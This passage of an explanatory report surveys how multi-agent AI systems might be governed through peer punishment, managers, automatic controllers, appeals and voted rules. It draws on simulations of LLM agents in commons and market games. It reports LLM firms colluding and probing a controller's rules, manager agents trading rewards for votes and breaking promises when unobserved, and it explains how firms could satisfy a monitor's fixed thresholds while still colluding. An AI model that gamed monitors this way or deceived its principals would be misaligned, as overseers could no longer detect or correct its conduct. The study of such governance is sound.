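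Reasoning models can also do well in a shared-resource game. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fishery in which agents aren't told how actions lead to payoffs and have to work this out from their own results and from what they see of others. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish a peer, and each round they vote on a common rule. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves.

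When fish multiplied quickly, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often lasted the full 50 rounds, significantly longer than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds, after settling on lower catches. The contrast with the token game may arise because even a selfish fisher that plans ahead has a reason to hold back, since it will draw on the same stock next round, whereas withholding tokens from a common pot does no such lasting damage.

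Gupta and colleagues also ran the fishery with ten simple programs in place of language models and switched off punishment after 15 rounds. Cooperation soon declined, and the fish stock ran down faster than when punishment continued. A collective that relies on peers to punish can lose any one of them without much harm, but it is vulnerable if they all stop punishing at once, for instance because an update to a shared model makes them less willing to do it.

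They didn't run the same test on language models, but they did remove other parts of the system. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about how successful peers behaved, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only voting. Copying successful peers may even weaken enforcement, because an agent that never pays to punish will tend to earn more than one that does.

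#### When peers punish the wrong agents

Peer punishment lets each member decide whom to punish, and some decide badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compared six model sizes of Qwen 2.5 with people in a ten-round public-goods game for groups of four. When players could punish one another, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens out of 20, while the models' contributions fell at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

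Part of the reason may be that the punishment often fell on the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. In the clearest case, agents received about 6 more units of punishment for every extra 10 tokens they contributed. Only the largest model mainly punished low contributors. People sometimes punish cooperators in retaliation for an earlier punishment, but for the models, being punished in one round had almost no bearing on punishing in the next. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference either.

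These findings are tentative because the direction of punishment changed with model size and wording, and the software counted any answer it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish. The models were also small by current standards. Their instructions didn't state that contributing was the rule, and they couldn't talk to each other, so they had no agreed standard to enforce. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's human participants also ended up worse off when they could punish but not talk.

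#### Why penalising enforcers backfires

An institution might see punishment by peers as vigilantism and try to suppress it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models the consequences. Its simulated population plays the prisoner's dilemma using four strategies. Defectors never cooperate, while the other three types always do. Plain cooperators do nothing more, but punishers give up some of their own payoff to reduce that of any defector they meet, and rewarders give up some of theirs to increase that of other cooperators. Individuals tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs.

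The model expresses second-order free-riding in one line. If a share y of the population defects and punishing costs ε, then in a population where everyone meets at random

punisher's average payoff = plain cooperator's average payoff − εy

When a fifth of the population defects and each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.6, a punisher earns on average 0.12 less per game than a cooperator that never punishes. The two earn the same only when no defectors are left, so punishers keep falling behind plain cooperators as long as there is anyone to punish.

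An institution that also fines the punishers widens this gap. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated one on a grid of 10,000 players, cooperation fell almost to zero at nearly every combination of cost and impact, lower than with no institution at all. The fine reduced cooperation because punishers are themselves cooperators and were also holding the defectors back. Fining defectors worked best. It also allowed cooperators who don't punish to survive where punishment was too costly for peers to sustain, which is an argument for having an institution punish defectors.

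When the institution gave out rewards instead, rewarding punishers raised cooperation, but rewarding plain cooperators hardly changed it. High cooperation did not always mean high total welfare, because punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished. Defectors survived in every outcome. At a cost of 0.6, even with punishment at its most powerful, the best system of fines kept less than a third of the initial cooperation.

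A platform could make this mistake unintentionally, for example by charging bystanders a fee to report a violation. However, the punishers in this model only punish defectors, so its results don't justify protecting agents that punish contributors or file false reports. A platform has to penalise those agents without making honest enforcement more expensive.

### Managers

Appointing a manager settles who should punish, but the manager may have little reason to do it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager to the five-agent game described above. The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from a worker or gives a worker 3. The manager pays for both out of its own earnings, so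 it keeps more tokens if it does nothing.

Seyedin and colleagues first ran groups of identical agents with no manager and no communication. They counted an agent as cooperating if it contributed anything, so Claude scores 100% in the table even though it gave only half its tokens. The last two columns count private offers to trade favours, such as a reward for a vote, in later groups with an elected manager.

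| Model | Cooperation at baseline | Average contribution, of 20 | Deals per 100 turns, unpaid manager | Deals per 100 turns, paid manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.0 | 12.0 | 26.0 |

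#### What enforcement changed

With a manager, cooperation rose from 16% to 100% among Grok agents, and from 0% to between 56% and 76% among Qwen agents, depending on how the group got its manager. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to enforcement, but communication may account for most of it. Unlike the baseline groups, the groups with managers could also communicate. In a separate test with communication but no manager, cooperation reached 95% among Grok agents and 62% among Qwen agents.

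Mixed groups, each with five of the six models, give a cleaner comparison because their agents could talk both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99% to 100% in every mix. Without one, it stayed high in the group that had no Qwen agent and fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the others. In a group of five, one agent that never contributed would lower cooperation by 20 points, so the manager's effect was roughly to make one defector cooperate.

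Groups could sometimes sustain cooperation without a manager. A group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept it at 99.5% for all 20 rounds. But in every unmanaged group that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two had drifted towards contributing nothing by the end.

Seyedin and colleagues' figures suggest that the choice of manager also mattered, although the researchers conclude that cooperation depends on who the workers are, not on who manages them. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager, compared with 56% to 76% in groups made up entirely of Qwen agents. Claude workers gave all or nearly all of their tokens under a Claude or Grok manager but only half under a Qwen manager.

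Good contributors were not always good managers. Grok contributed little as a worker in the baseline groups, yet the groups it managed were among the most prosperous. GPT-4o contributed reliably but rarely used its powers as manager, and its groups came fifth out of six. Its inaction had the same effect on the group as second-order free-riding, whatever the reason for it.

Each setting had only five trials, and the results could vary widely. With no manager and no communication, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another. Differences of a few points between settings therefore mean little.

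#### Wages and oversight

A salary could make up for what a manager spends on punishing. When Seyedin and colleagues paid managers 5 tokens a round, three models that had never offered private deals began to do so, and Qwen more than doubled its rate. The agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward.

Managers received their full salary even if they never punished anyone, so the salary encouraged agents to win the job without giving them any extra reason to enforce the rules. The Spanish guards received a share of the fines, which did reward enforcement, but paying an AI manager that way would give it a reason to fine innocent workers. Claude made many deals and still led some of the most prosperous groups, so deal-making did not always go with poor management.

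Seyedin and colleagues also varied what agents could see of the manager's punishments. They counted a public promise as broken when the agent's contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%. When everyone saw each punishment and the reason for it, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke their promises. When the punished agent could not see who had punished it or why, and the others saw nothing, these models broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. DeepSeek broke none in any condition, and Qwen broke around 21% throughout.

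The increases are small, but publicity should also help because a fine can deter other agents only if they see it.

A bad manager can do more harm than a bad peer, because nobody else can take over the punishing. Elections were not enough to make the manager accountable. Workers could vote for a new manager every five rounds, but groups of identical agents kept theirs in all 27 elections. Mixed groups changed manager in only 4 of 48, each time between Grok and Claude. The incumbent usually won because the other votes were split among several challengers.

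### An automatic controller

An automatic controller gains nothing from leaving offences unpunished, and it cannot trade favours for votes. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built one to stop language models from colluding in a simulated market. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) set out the theory in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They argue that safety training for individual agents is not enough, because agents that each pursue a harmless goal can still collude. They propose changing the incentives agents face so that following the rules is the most rewarding choice.

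The core of the system is a governance graph, a published list of the positions a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. It has five states:

- Active: the firm is in good standing.
- Warning: the firm receives a public notice but pays nothing.
- Fined: the firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The rate rises with repeated violations.
- Suspended: the firm cannot produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
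- Credited: the firm is on its way back from a fine to good standing.

A firm faces harsher penalties as evidence against it builds up, much as under the graduated sanctions described earlier. Its penalties can also ease, because warnings and suspensions expire and two consecutive rounds of acceptable conduct earn a credit that lowers a fine by one level.

Two programs run the graph. The Oracle looks for violations, and the Controller imposes the consequences. Each round, the Oracle applies fixed numerical tests to the public record of each firm's output and opens a case if the figures cross a threshold. Published rules then determine a move on the graph. The Controller checks that the graph allows the move, carries it out and records it in a permanent log. Both firms receive notice of their own and each other's standing before their next decision.

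Neither program uses a language model, so enforcement takes little compute and the same evidence always leads to the same result. The firms pay fines but don't have to pay for monitoring or decide when to punish, which removes second-order free-riding among them. On a real platform, the operator would pay the running costs and could recover them through fees.

#### The market test

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sell the same two products. One firm makes product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product that costs it less to make.

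If demand falls linearly to zero at a price of $100, competing firms would charge about $63, while a firm with a product to itself would charge $70. Dividing the market raises each firm's profit by about 25%, so a fifth of a colluding firm's profit comes from collusion. A fine of 35% of profit removes the incentive to collude if the firm expects to pay it in more than 57% of the rounds in which it colludes. At the top rate of 100%, 20% of those rounds would be enough.

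The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model or different models. In 90 runs, they had no rules about competition. In another 90, their instructions included a written "constitution" with a ban on collusion and a warning that someone might be monitoring their decisions. In the other 90, they operated under the governance graph. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with a competitive market.

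| | No rules | Written constitution | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition made almost no difference on average, but its effect varied by model. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. The governance graph lowered the score for all six pairings.

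It did so by punishing often. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 governed runs. No run scored 0. The Controller therefore kept collusion down without eliminating it, and many firms kept testing the rules after reading them.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because governed firms also received a notice every round with their standing and advice to "diversify across commodities". The firms with a written constitution received the same fixed text each time. A fourth group with the notices but no fines would have separated the effect of information from that of punishment.

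#### What a fixed controller misses

The Oracle's tests and the collusion score use the same two measures, specialisation and market concentration. Firms could improve both without competing harder. Suppose each firm made half of each product, and together they kept output low enough to hold the price at $70. Neither would specialise or dominate, so they would score 0 while customers paid the collusive price. The Oracle also checks for quantities that stay too similar or move together, but firms that knew this could vary their shares in opposite directions from round to round.

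Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without changing the behaviour those thresholds are meant to catch. The fall in profits doesn't settle whether this happened, because fines reduce profits even if prices stay the same. A peer or manager might notice that prices had stayed suspiciously high, but the Oracle can only run the tests it has. It also can't detect why a firm specialises, so a firm that dropped a product because its machinery had broken down would look the same as one dividing the market.

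A badly chosen threshold in an automatic controller affects every firm that crosses it until somebody changes the rule, while one peer's bad judgement affects only the few agents it punishes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid false accusations, even though this meant missing some early collusion. The log links each sanction to the evidence and rule behind it, which helps to trace errors. If the controller breaks down, all enforcement stops, as it did when Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment in their fishery. Agents that had always left enforcement to the controller might be slow to take over.

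Automation also does not remove the need to trust somebody. The Controller can impose only the sanctions on the published list, but a person or company writes that list, chooses the thresholds and runs the software. In the experiment, the researchers did this and the firms had no say. The system records a digital fingerprint of the rules that changes if anyone alters them, so members can detect a change but cannot prevent one. A marketplace operator that also sold its own products could publish its rules in full, apply them exactly and still set the thresholds to favour itself.

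## Disputes, appeals and the way back to good standing

Peers, managers and automatic controllers will sometimes punish an agent that has done nothing wrong. If the agent retaliates, a single mistake can start a long series of reprisals. In a model with two agents, this does a lot of damage, but a little forgiveness prevents most of it.

### How one mistake spreads

Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets 0. Both agents use a strategy called tit for tat, which means they start by cooperating and then copy the other's previous move.

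Two agents that start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move will cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. Suppose agent A defects by accident in round 10. In round 11, B copies the defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 12 they swap roles, and they keep taking turns to defect until another accident, which is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation.

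In the long run, each agent cooperates only half the time, however small the error rate. Let e be the chance of an error and p the chance that an agent cooperates in a given round. The other agent cooperates in the next round if it correctly copies cooperation or miscopies a defection. Once the pattern has settled, the chance of this must also equal p:

p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

This simplifies to p = 1 − p, so p is 1/2. The error rate affects only how fast cooperation declines. If 1% of moves are errors, cooperation falls to 75% after about 34 rounds. If 0.1% are errors, the same drop takes about 350 rounds. Average earnings eventually drop from 3 a round to 2.25.

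The remedy is to forgive some defections. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this strategy, called "generous tit for tat", in the early 1990s. Suppose each agent forgives one defection in three. A mistaken defection then provokes retaliation only two-thirds of the time, that retaliation provokes another two-thirds of the time, and so on. On average, each mistake leads to three defections, including the mistake itself. With a 1% error rate, each agent cooperates about 97% of the time.

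At these payoffs, one in three defections is also the most they can forgive without making cheating profitable. An agent that defects once against a cooperative partner gains 2, because it earns 5 instead of 3. If it then cooperates and its partner retaliates, it loses 3. When the partner forgives a share q of defections, the expected loss is 3(1 − q), which is at least 2 only if q is at most 1/3.

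A persistent defector benefits from this generosity. It earns 1 a round against strict tit for tat after the first round, but against the generous version it earns 5 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, or 2.33 on average, while its partner's earnings fall from 1 to 0.67. It would earn nearly 3 by cooperating, so an opportunist has a reason to stop, but a persistent defector will go on collecting the extra 1.33. Its partner can limit the loss by keeping a record of defections. An honest agent with a 1% error rate defects in about three rounds out of a hundred, so it's safe to stop forgiving after ten defections in a row.

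Random forgiveness clears cheats at the same rate as honest agents. In the earlier example, a check flagged 90 cheats and 45 honest agents. Forgiving a third of them at random would clear 30 cheats and 15 honest agents. A review that decided nine cases in ten correctly would clear about 40 honest agents and only 9 cheats, so a collective has good reason to spend resources on one.

### The Valencia water court

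The irrigators of Valencia settle their disputes in a court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, that meets every Thursday at noon outside the cathedral. Each canal community elects a farmer, called a syndic, to run its affairs, and the syndics of eight canals serve as judges. According to a leaflet from the court (Tribunal de las Aguas, 2026), syndics must farm their own land and have a reputation for honesty. They need no legal training.

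Most cases start when a canal guard reports an offence, such as taking water out of turn or leaving a ditch dirty. Fairén Guillén's *The Oral and Efficient Process Before the Thousand-Year-Old the Valencian Water Tribunal* describes a private inquiry before the trial. The canal's syndic checks the evidence and can close the case if the two sides reach an agreement that doesn't harm the wider community.

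Otherwise the guard summons the accused for the following Thursday. According to the Tribunal de las Aguas' *Operation*, both sides speak for themselves, without lawyers or written documents. They can call witnesses or ask the judges to inspect the site. The judges decide immediately afterwards.

The syndic of the litigants' canal takes no part in the decision, and syndics from the opposite bank of the river propose the verdict. There was once a financial reason for such a rule. *Tribunal de las Aguas y Acequia de Quart* (Alejos Tordera, Amat de Swert and colleagues, 2013) summarises one canal's rules from 1709, which divided some fines between the accuser, the community and the syndic. A syndic who judged cases from his own canal would have profited from convictions.

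The process is fast and cheap. Each week the court deals with offences committed since the previous Thursday, and it can postpone a case for at most 21 days, according to the Tribunal de las Aguas' *Key features*. The judges are unpaid and the court charges no fees, though the accused pays the guards' or bailiff's travel expenses.

Only 20 to 25 disputes a year went to trial, out of hundreds among about 10,000 farmers, according to a 2017 AFP report in The Local. The court's vice-president said that mediation settled 90% of disputes, sometimes minutes before the session. In one case that reached the judges, a farmer complained that builders working on a neighbour's house had polluted his water with cement and paint. The neighbour accepted the ruling at once and was later fined €2,000.

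Nobody can appeal against a verdict. According to Fairén Guillén, this is because crops would be ruined while the farmers waited for a second decision. The court therefore has to prevent mistakes before it imposes a penalty, so it needs good evidence. Its weakness is that the judges more or less assume the guards are telling the truth. That may be reasonable for guards whom the farmers know and can dismiss, but it would be dangerous with an AI detector that wrongly flags one honest agent in twenty.

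Valencia's water court decides only whether the accused is guilty. The canal's written rules set the penalty, and the canal's syndic carries it out. Perilla Granados and Meza Prada (2026), in *El Tribunal de las Aguas de la Vega de Valencia*, write that nobody disobeys the rulings, and they attribute this to the farmers' respect for the court. Their evidence is published work and a visit to the court, and much of the published praise comes from the court itself or from Fairén Guillén, who was one of its honorary judges.

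Canal officials also control the water, so respect may not be the whole explanation. Under the 1709 rules, a farmer who ignored three demands for unpaid canal dues got no water until he paid, and owed a further ten pounds if he irrigated anyway. This restricted the debtor without expelling him, and he always knew that paying would restore his water.

### What an agent system needs

An AI platform that punishes its members needs six things:

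1. Notice of the charge. The platform tells the agent and its operator which action broke which rule. It should do so at the start of the agent's next session, since the agent may remember nothing.
2. Evidence that both sides can inspect, such as the logs or outputs behind the charge.
3. A judge with no stake in the result. This rules out the accuser, the accused's competitors and anyone who receives a share of the fine.
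4. A time limit, with a rule for what happens if the judge misses it. If the penalty then stands, a slow court punishes the innocent, and if it lapses, guilty agents gain by stalling.
5. Reversal of the penalty. An agent that wins should get back its fine and have the offence removed from its record, or its next mistake will cost it more than it should.
6. A way back for the guilty, with conditions they know in advance.

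*Deliberative Curation*, Johnson's set of rules for a shared knowledge base, has nearly all of these for disputes about whether an entry belongs there, but far fewer for an agent that wants to contest its own punishment.

| Step | Dispute over an entry | Penalty on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The challenger gives a reason | The agent can look up its standing, and the platform notifies the operator of heavier penalties |
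| Evidence | The challenger submits it | No procedure |
| Judge | A new panel, without the original reviewers | No procedure |
| Time limit | A deadline, after which humans take over | A deadline for repairing a faulty agent |
| Reversal | The entry returns to normal use | Only if the platform later finds that the agent was faulty |
| Way back | Resubmission after a wait, with new evidence or a revision | Full participation after a repair, but nothing after a ban |

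Excluding the original reviewers matters because everyone who approved an entry loses reputation if the new panel removes it. When the panel can't agree, the case goes to an arbiter, who considers whether the process was fair, and a human makes the final decision. Johnson's simulation left out arbitration, so there are no results on how well it works.

In Pitt and colleagues' simulated institution, agents could win appeals and return after a suspension, two steps that Johnson's penalties mostly lack. But the monitor never made a mistake, so every accused agent had broken a rule, even if by accident. The simulation therefore tested leniency but not the correction of false accusations.

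Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make a broader case for procedures like these in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They argue that agent societies need institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and they warn of "punishment cascades" and "failures of repair". The two agents that endlessly copy each other's defections show both problems. The paper proposes experiments that would vary the models, the resource, the type of enforcement and the way relations are repaired, but reports no results.

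Other researchers have tested some of these four properties much more than others. Proportional penalties have the most evidence, from several simulations and an experiment with people. Seyedin and colleagues came close to testing interpretability when they hid the reasons for punishments, but they also hid who had imposed them. The evidence for legitimacy comes largely from experiments in which people chose their own sanctions. Reversibility has the least evidence. The governance graph that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built gave every fined firm a way back to good standing, so their experiment can't show how much that contributed.

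### Too many appeals

A software agent can write an appeal in seconds. If appealing is free, every penalised agent has an incentive to appeal, guilty or not, because it loses nothing if the appeal fails.

A deposit that the platform returns only if the appeal succeeds would discourage hopeless appeals. Suppose the fine is 10 and the deposit is 5. An innocent agent with a 90% chance of winning gains 8.5 on average by appealing, while a guilty one with a 10% chance loses 3.5. With a fine F and a deposit D, an appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above D/(F + D), or one in three in this example.

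Deposits work less well for appeals against expulsion. If a place in the collective is worth 500, a guilty agent with a 10% chance of winning will appeal unless the deposit is more than about 55. Keeping the threshold at a one-in-three chance would take a deposit of 250, which many honest agents couldn't afford. A platform might instead allow each operator, rather than each agent, one free appeal against expulsion in a given period.

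Delay can also make a hopeless appeal profitable. If the platform suspends the penalty until the judge decides, a cheat that gains 5 units a round recovers its 5-unit deposit in one round. The platform should therefore keep restrictions in place during an appeal and compensate agents whose appeals succeed. Johnson proposes a similar approach for illegal or dangerous entries, in which the platform would hide an entry as soon as a quick assessment found the complaint credible, and a full review could restore it later.

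Johnson also limits how many disputes an agent can file in a given period and takes reputation from those who lose. In the simulation, no agent reached the limit. There is also a separate limit on disputes per entry. Once an entry reaches that limit, it stays as it is until an administrator steps in, so a group of trusted agents could protect a false entry by challenging it weakly until nobody else could challenge it.

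### Judges that share a model with the accused

As with repeated checks, a judge that runs on the same model as the detector will often repeat the detector's mistakes and uphold false accusations. A judge that runs on the same model as the accused is more likely to acquit wrongly, because if the agent broke a rule by misreading it, the judge may misread it in the same way. Johnson hopes that open participation will attract reviewers with different models, but does not require this diversity and calls it an open problem.

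In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having each record a judgement before seeing the others'. Törnberg has not tested this on appeals, but Johnson's simulation supports recording judgements separately. When reviewers of new entries could see one another's votes, the share of accepted entries that were good fell from 82.6% to 74.4%. That was the largest effect of any feature Johnson tested, though it depended on including some agents that copied the most reputable voter.

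Even models from different families can share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Where possible, a platform should settle disputes with evidence that no model has to interpret, for instance by running the disputed code again, much as the Valencian judges visit the canal. Such evidence would also help when an accused agent hides instructions to the judge in its written defence.

### Disputes between platforms

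A verdict is useless if nobody can enforce it. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes that cross platforms. If an agent on one platform pays an agent on another for data and receives rubbish, the buyer's platform can't fine the seller, and the seller's platform may not want to penalise its own customer.

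In this example, the seller's owner is answerable for the bad data. Baronchelli draws here on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that a representative acting with authority binds the person represented. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a result that emerges from many separate decisions. Baronchelli cites simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, so customers lose money even though no firm agreed to anything with its rivals.

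People may also not know that they have a complaint. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a week-long marketplace in December 2025, agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or weaker model. Baronchelli reports that people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as almost equally fair. They couldn't see what the stronger model would have got them.

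The Valencia court deals with part of this problem by having authority over eight canals instead of one. It can also judge outsiders who damage the irrigation system. If an outsider fails to appear, the court can still convict, and the victim can use the conviction as evidence in an ordinary civil suit. But when whole communities of irrigators couldn't settle a dispute, they usually asked the governor to arbitrate, according to a history that Perilla Granados and Meza Prada quote.

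AI platforms have no governor, and Baronchelli would rather divide powers among several institutions, as markets do, than give them to a single sovereign. Platforms could, for example, agree on a shared tribunal and each leave a deposit with it, so that it could compensate a victim even if the losing platform didn't cooperate. If a platform refused to join, anyone its agents harmed would have to sue the agent's owner in the ordinary courts, which might take years.

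## Rules the agents write and vote on, including expulsion

A court can apply only the rules it has, and defectors look for gaps in them, such as those in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' fixed tests for collusion. Closing a gap requires a new rule, and Ostrom's third principle, collective choice, gives the members a say in writing it.

*Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) applies Ostrom's work to online platforms. There are three main reasons to let members change the rules: members know local conditions that a distant designer doesn't, they are more willing to follow rules they consider legitimate, and they can repair a rule when somebody finds a way round it. Repair is especially important in software, which applies a rule literally even in situations the rule's designers didn't foresee.

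Local knowledge and repair are useful only if members can change something, whereas legitimacy alone wouldn't require giving them real power. Frey and colleagues point out that a platform could improve its image with suggestion boxes and non-binding polls. They use the term "constitutional layer" for the rules about who may change the other rules, and how.

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, Martin Nowak and colleagues had successive groups of people draw on one resource, which each group could use up or partly leave for the next. Each group had five members, who played online (Harvard Gazette, 2014). When members decided individually how much to take, they almost always destroyed the resource, mainly because a minority took far too much. The resource lasted when members voted on the amount, but only if the result bound everyone. Voting let the majority restrain the heavy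 users, and it reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

The voting rule can also limit a defector's influence. Suppose five fishers each propose a catch limit, and the middle proposal becomes the limit for all. If three propose 10 tons, the limit is 10 whether the other two propose 11 or 50.

### Rules that track conditions but lack force

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested whether language-model agents write good rules for themselves. Groups of six agents played 40 rounds of a public-goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. Some groups had no rules. Others proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds. A third set received fixed rules that a search program had found by testing many candidates.

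The researchers varied the multiplier applied to the common pot. The scores combine output, survival and harm, and the highest possible score is about 0.60.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Fixed rules from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search program developed its rules under a multiplier of 1.5. Its rules required agents to contribute all their tokens and to punish anyone who didn't. At a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution destroys value, but the fixed rules still required agents to contribute, and those rules went from best to worst. The agents that voted could see the multiplier and wrote rules to suit it. This result supports Ostrom's argument about local knowledge.

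However, the voting agents did not propose paying to punish one another in any of 30 runs. Niranjani and colleagues go too far in concluding that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members, because only ten of the runs used the public-goods game, and one of the rules they quote from voting groups is a 5% penalty for low contributions. The larger problem was that the voted rules depended on agents complying voluntarily.

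### Laws that run as programs

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) solved that problem by having agents write laws as short programs that the simulation runs. The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, uses the GovSim lake with five agents and twelve rounds. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round, as in the earlier worked example, and starves if its catch and savings fall short.

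Each round has four steps:

1. The agents fish and then discuss what to do.
2. Each agent may propose one law. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove a member.
3. The software tests each law on a copy of the game. If the law fails, its author gets up to two chances to fix it.
4. The agents see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and vote. If a majority approves the law, it runs every round until they repeal it.

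Rehm compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk, at three levels of scarcity. Each of eight models played five runs in every setting. A run succeeded if it lasted twelve rounds and no member starved, and members removed by vote did not count as starved.

| | Sustainable catch once the lake stops shrinking | Catch that five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
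|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 tons | 35 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 tons | 35 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 tons | 35 tons | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance is promising but uncertain. Each run with laws had a matching run without them. In 12 of the 40 pairs, only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3, only the group without them did. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, but correcting for Rehm's six such comparisons raises the figure to 21%. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

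Under duress, the early surplus would have been just enough to cover the later shortage if the agents had saved it, but they rarely did, with or without laws.

### Voting to remove a member

Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed exactly four agents, so removing one early would save the rest. Agents often proposed removals and almost never approved them. These are the figures for all three levels of scarcity:

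| Type of law | Proposed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 1,012 | 35.4% |
| Support for members in need | 641 | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 366 | 1.6% |
| Removal that would not take effect yet | 98 | 7.1% |

Self-interest explains some of the rejections. Nearly all removal laws used a general criterion instead of a name, so agents sometimes learned from the test that a law they had written would remove them. In the runs under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when the test listed only other agents for removal, and 19% of the time when it listed them.

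Of the 118 laws that named victims under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed two or more members at once. The only one of those 91 to pass removed four of the five agents, including its author. It was described as a lottery, but its program ranked agents by length of service. All five had served equally long, so the first agent on the list stayed. That agent didn't starve, so the run counted as a success.

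To find out what drives these votes, Rehm slightly varied one law from a run. One version removed a member immediately and named that member on the ballot. Another named nobody and would remove members only if the stock fell to 10 tons. Approval was 8.3% for the first version and 54.7% for the second. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary of the second version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it.

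These two versions differ in both timing and naming, so Rehm separated the two in a follow-up:

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal later | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Timing made a bigger difference than naming the victim. Naming the victim on the ballot lowered approval of a later removal by 38.6 percentage points when the victim was the voter, but by only 5.5 when it was another agent.

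Agents may have had good reason to prefer the later removal, since it might never happen. But a stock of 10 tons supports a catch of only 5, less than one agent needs, so this law would remove a member too late to save the others. In the full game, all seven runs that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The groups that acted early may have been in better shape anyway, but removing a member before the stock runs low also leaves more fish for the others.

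In these votes, agents chose to remove members because the lake could not feed everyone, not to punish defectors, and those members had not necessarily broken any rule. Under the law that Rehm edited, the agent to be removed was the one that had caught the least, 5 tons when the others had caught 7. The results show that agents find it hard to expel anyone, but they might be more willing to expel a cheat.

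Another of Rehm's tests provides slight evidence of this. In 50% of cases, agents approved removing a member that had done nothing wrong. Approval fell to 40% when the instructions added that the removed agent would not survive for long, and to 23% when they instead said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The agents were right to object in this test. A fuller one would include a member that had broken a rule and ignored a warning.

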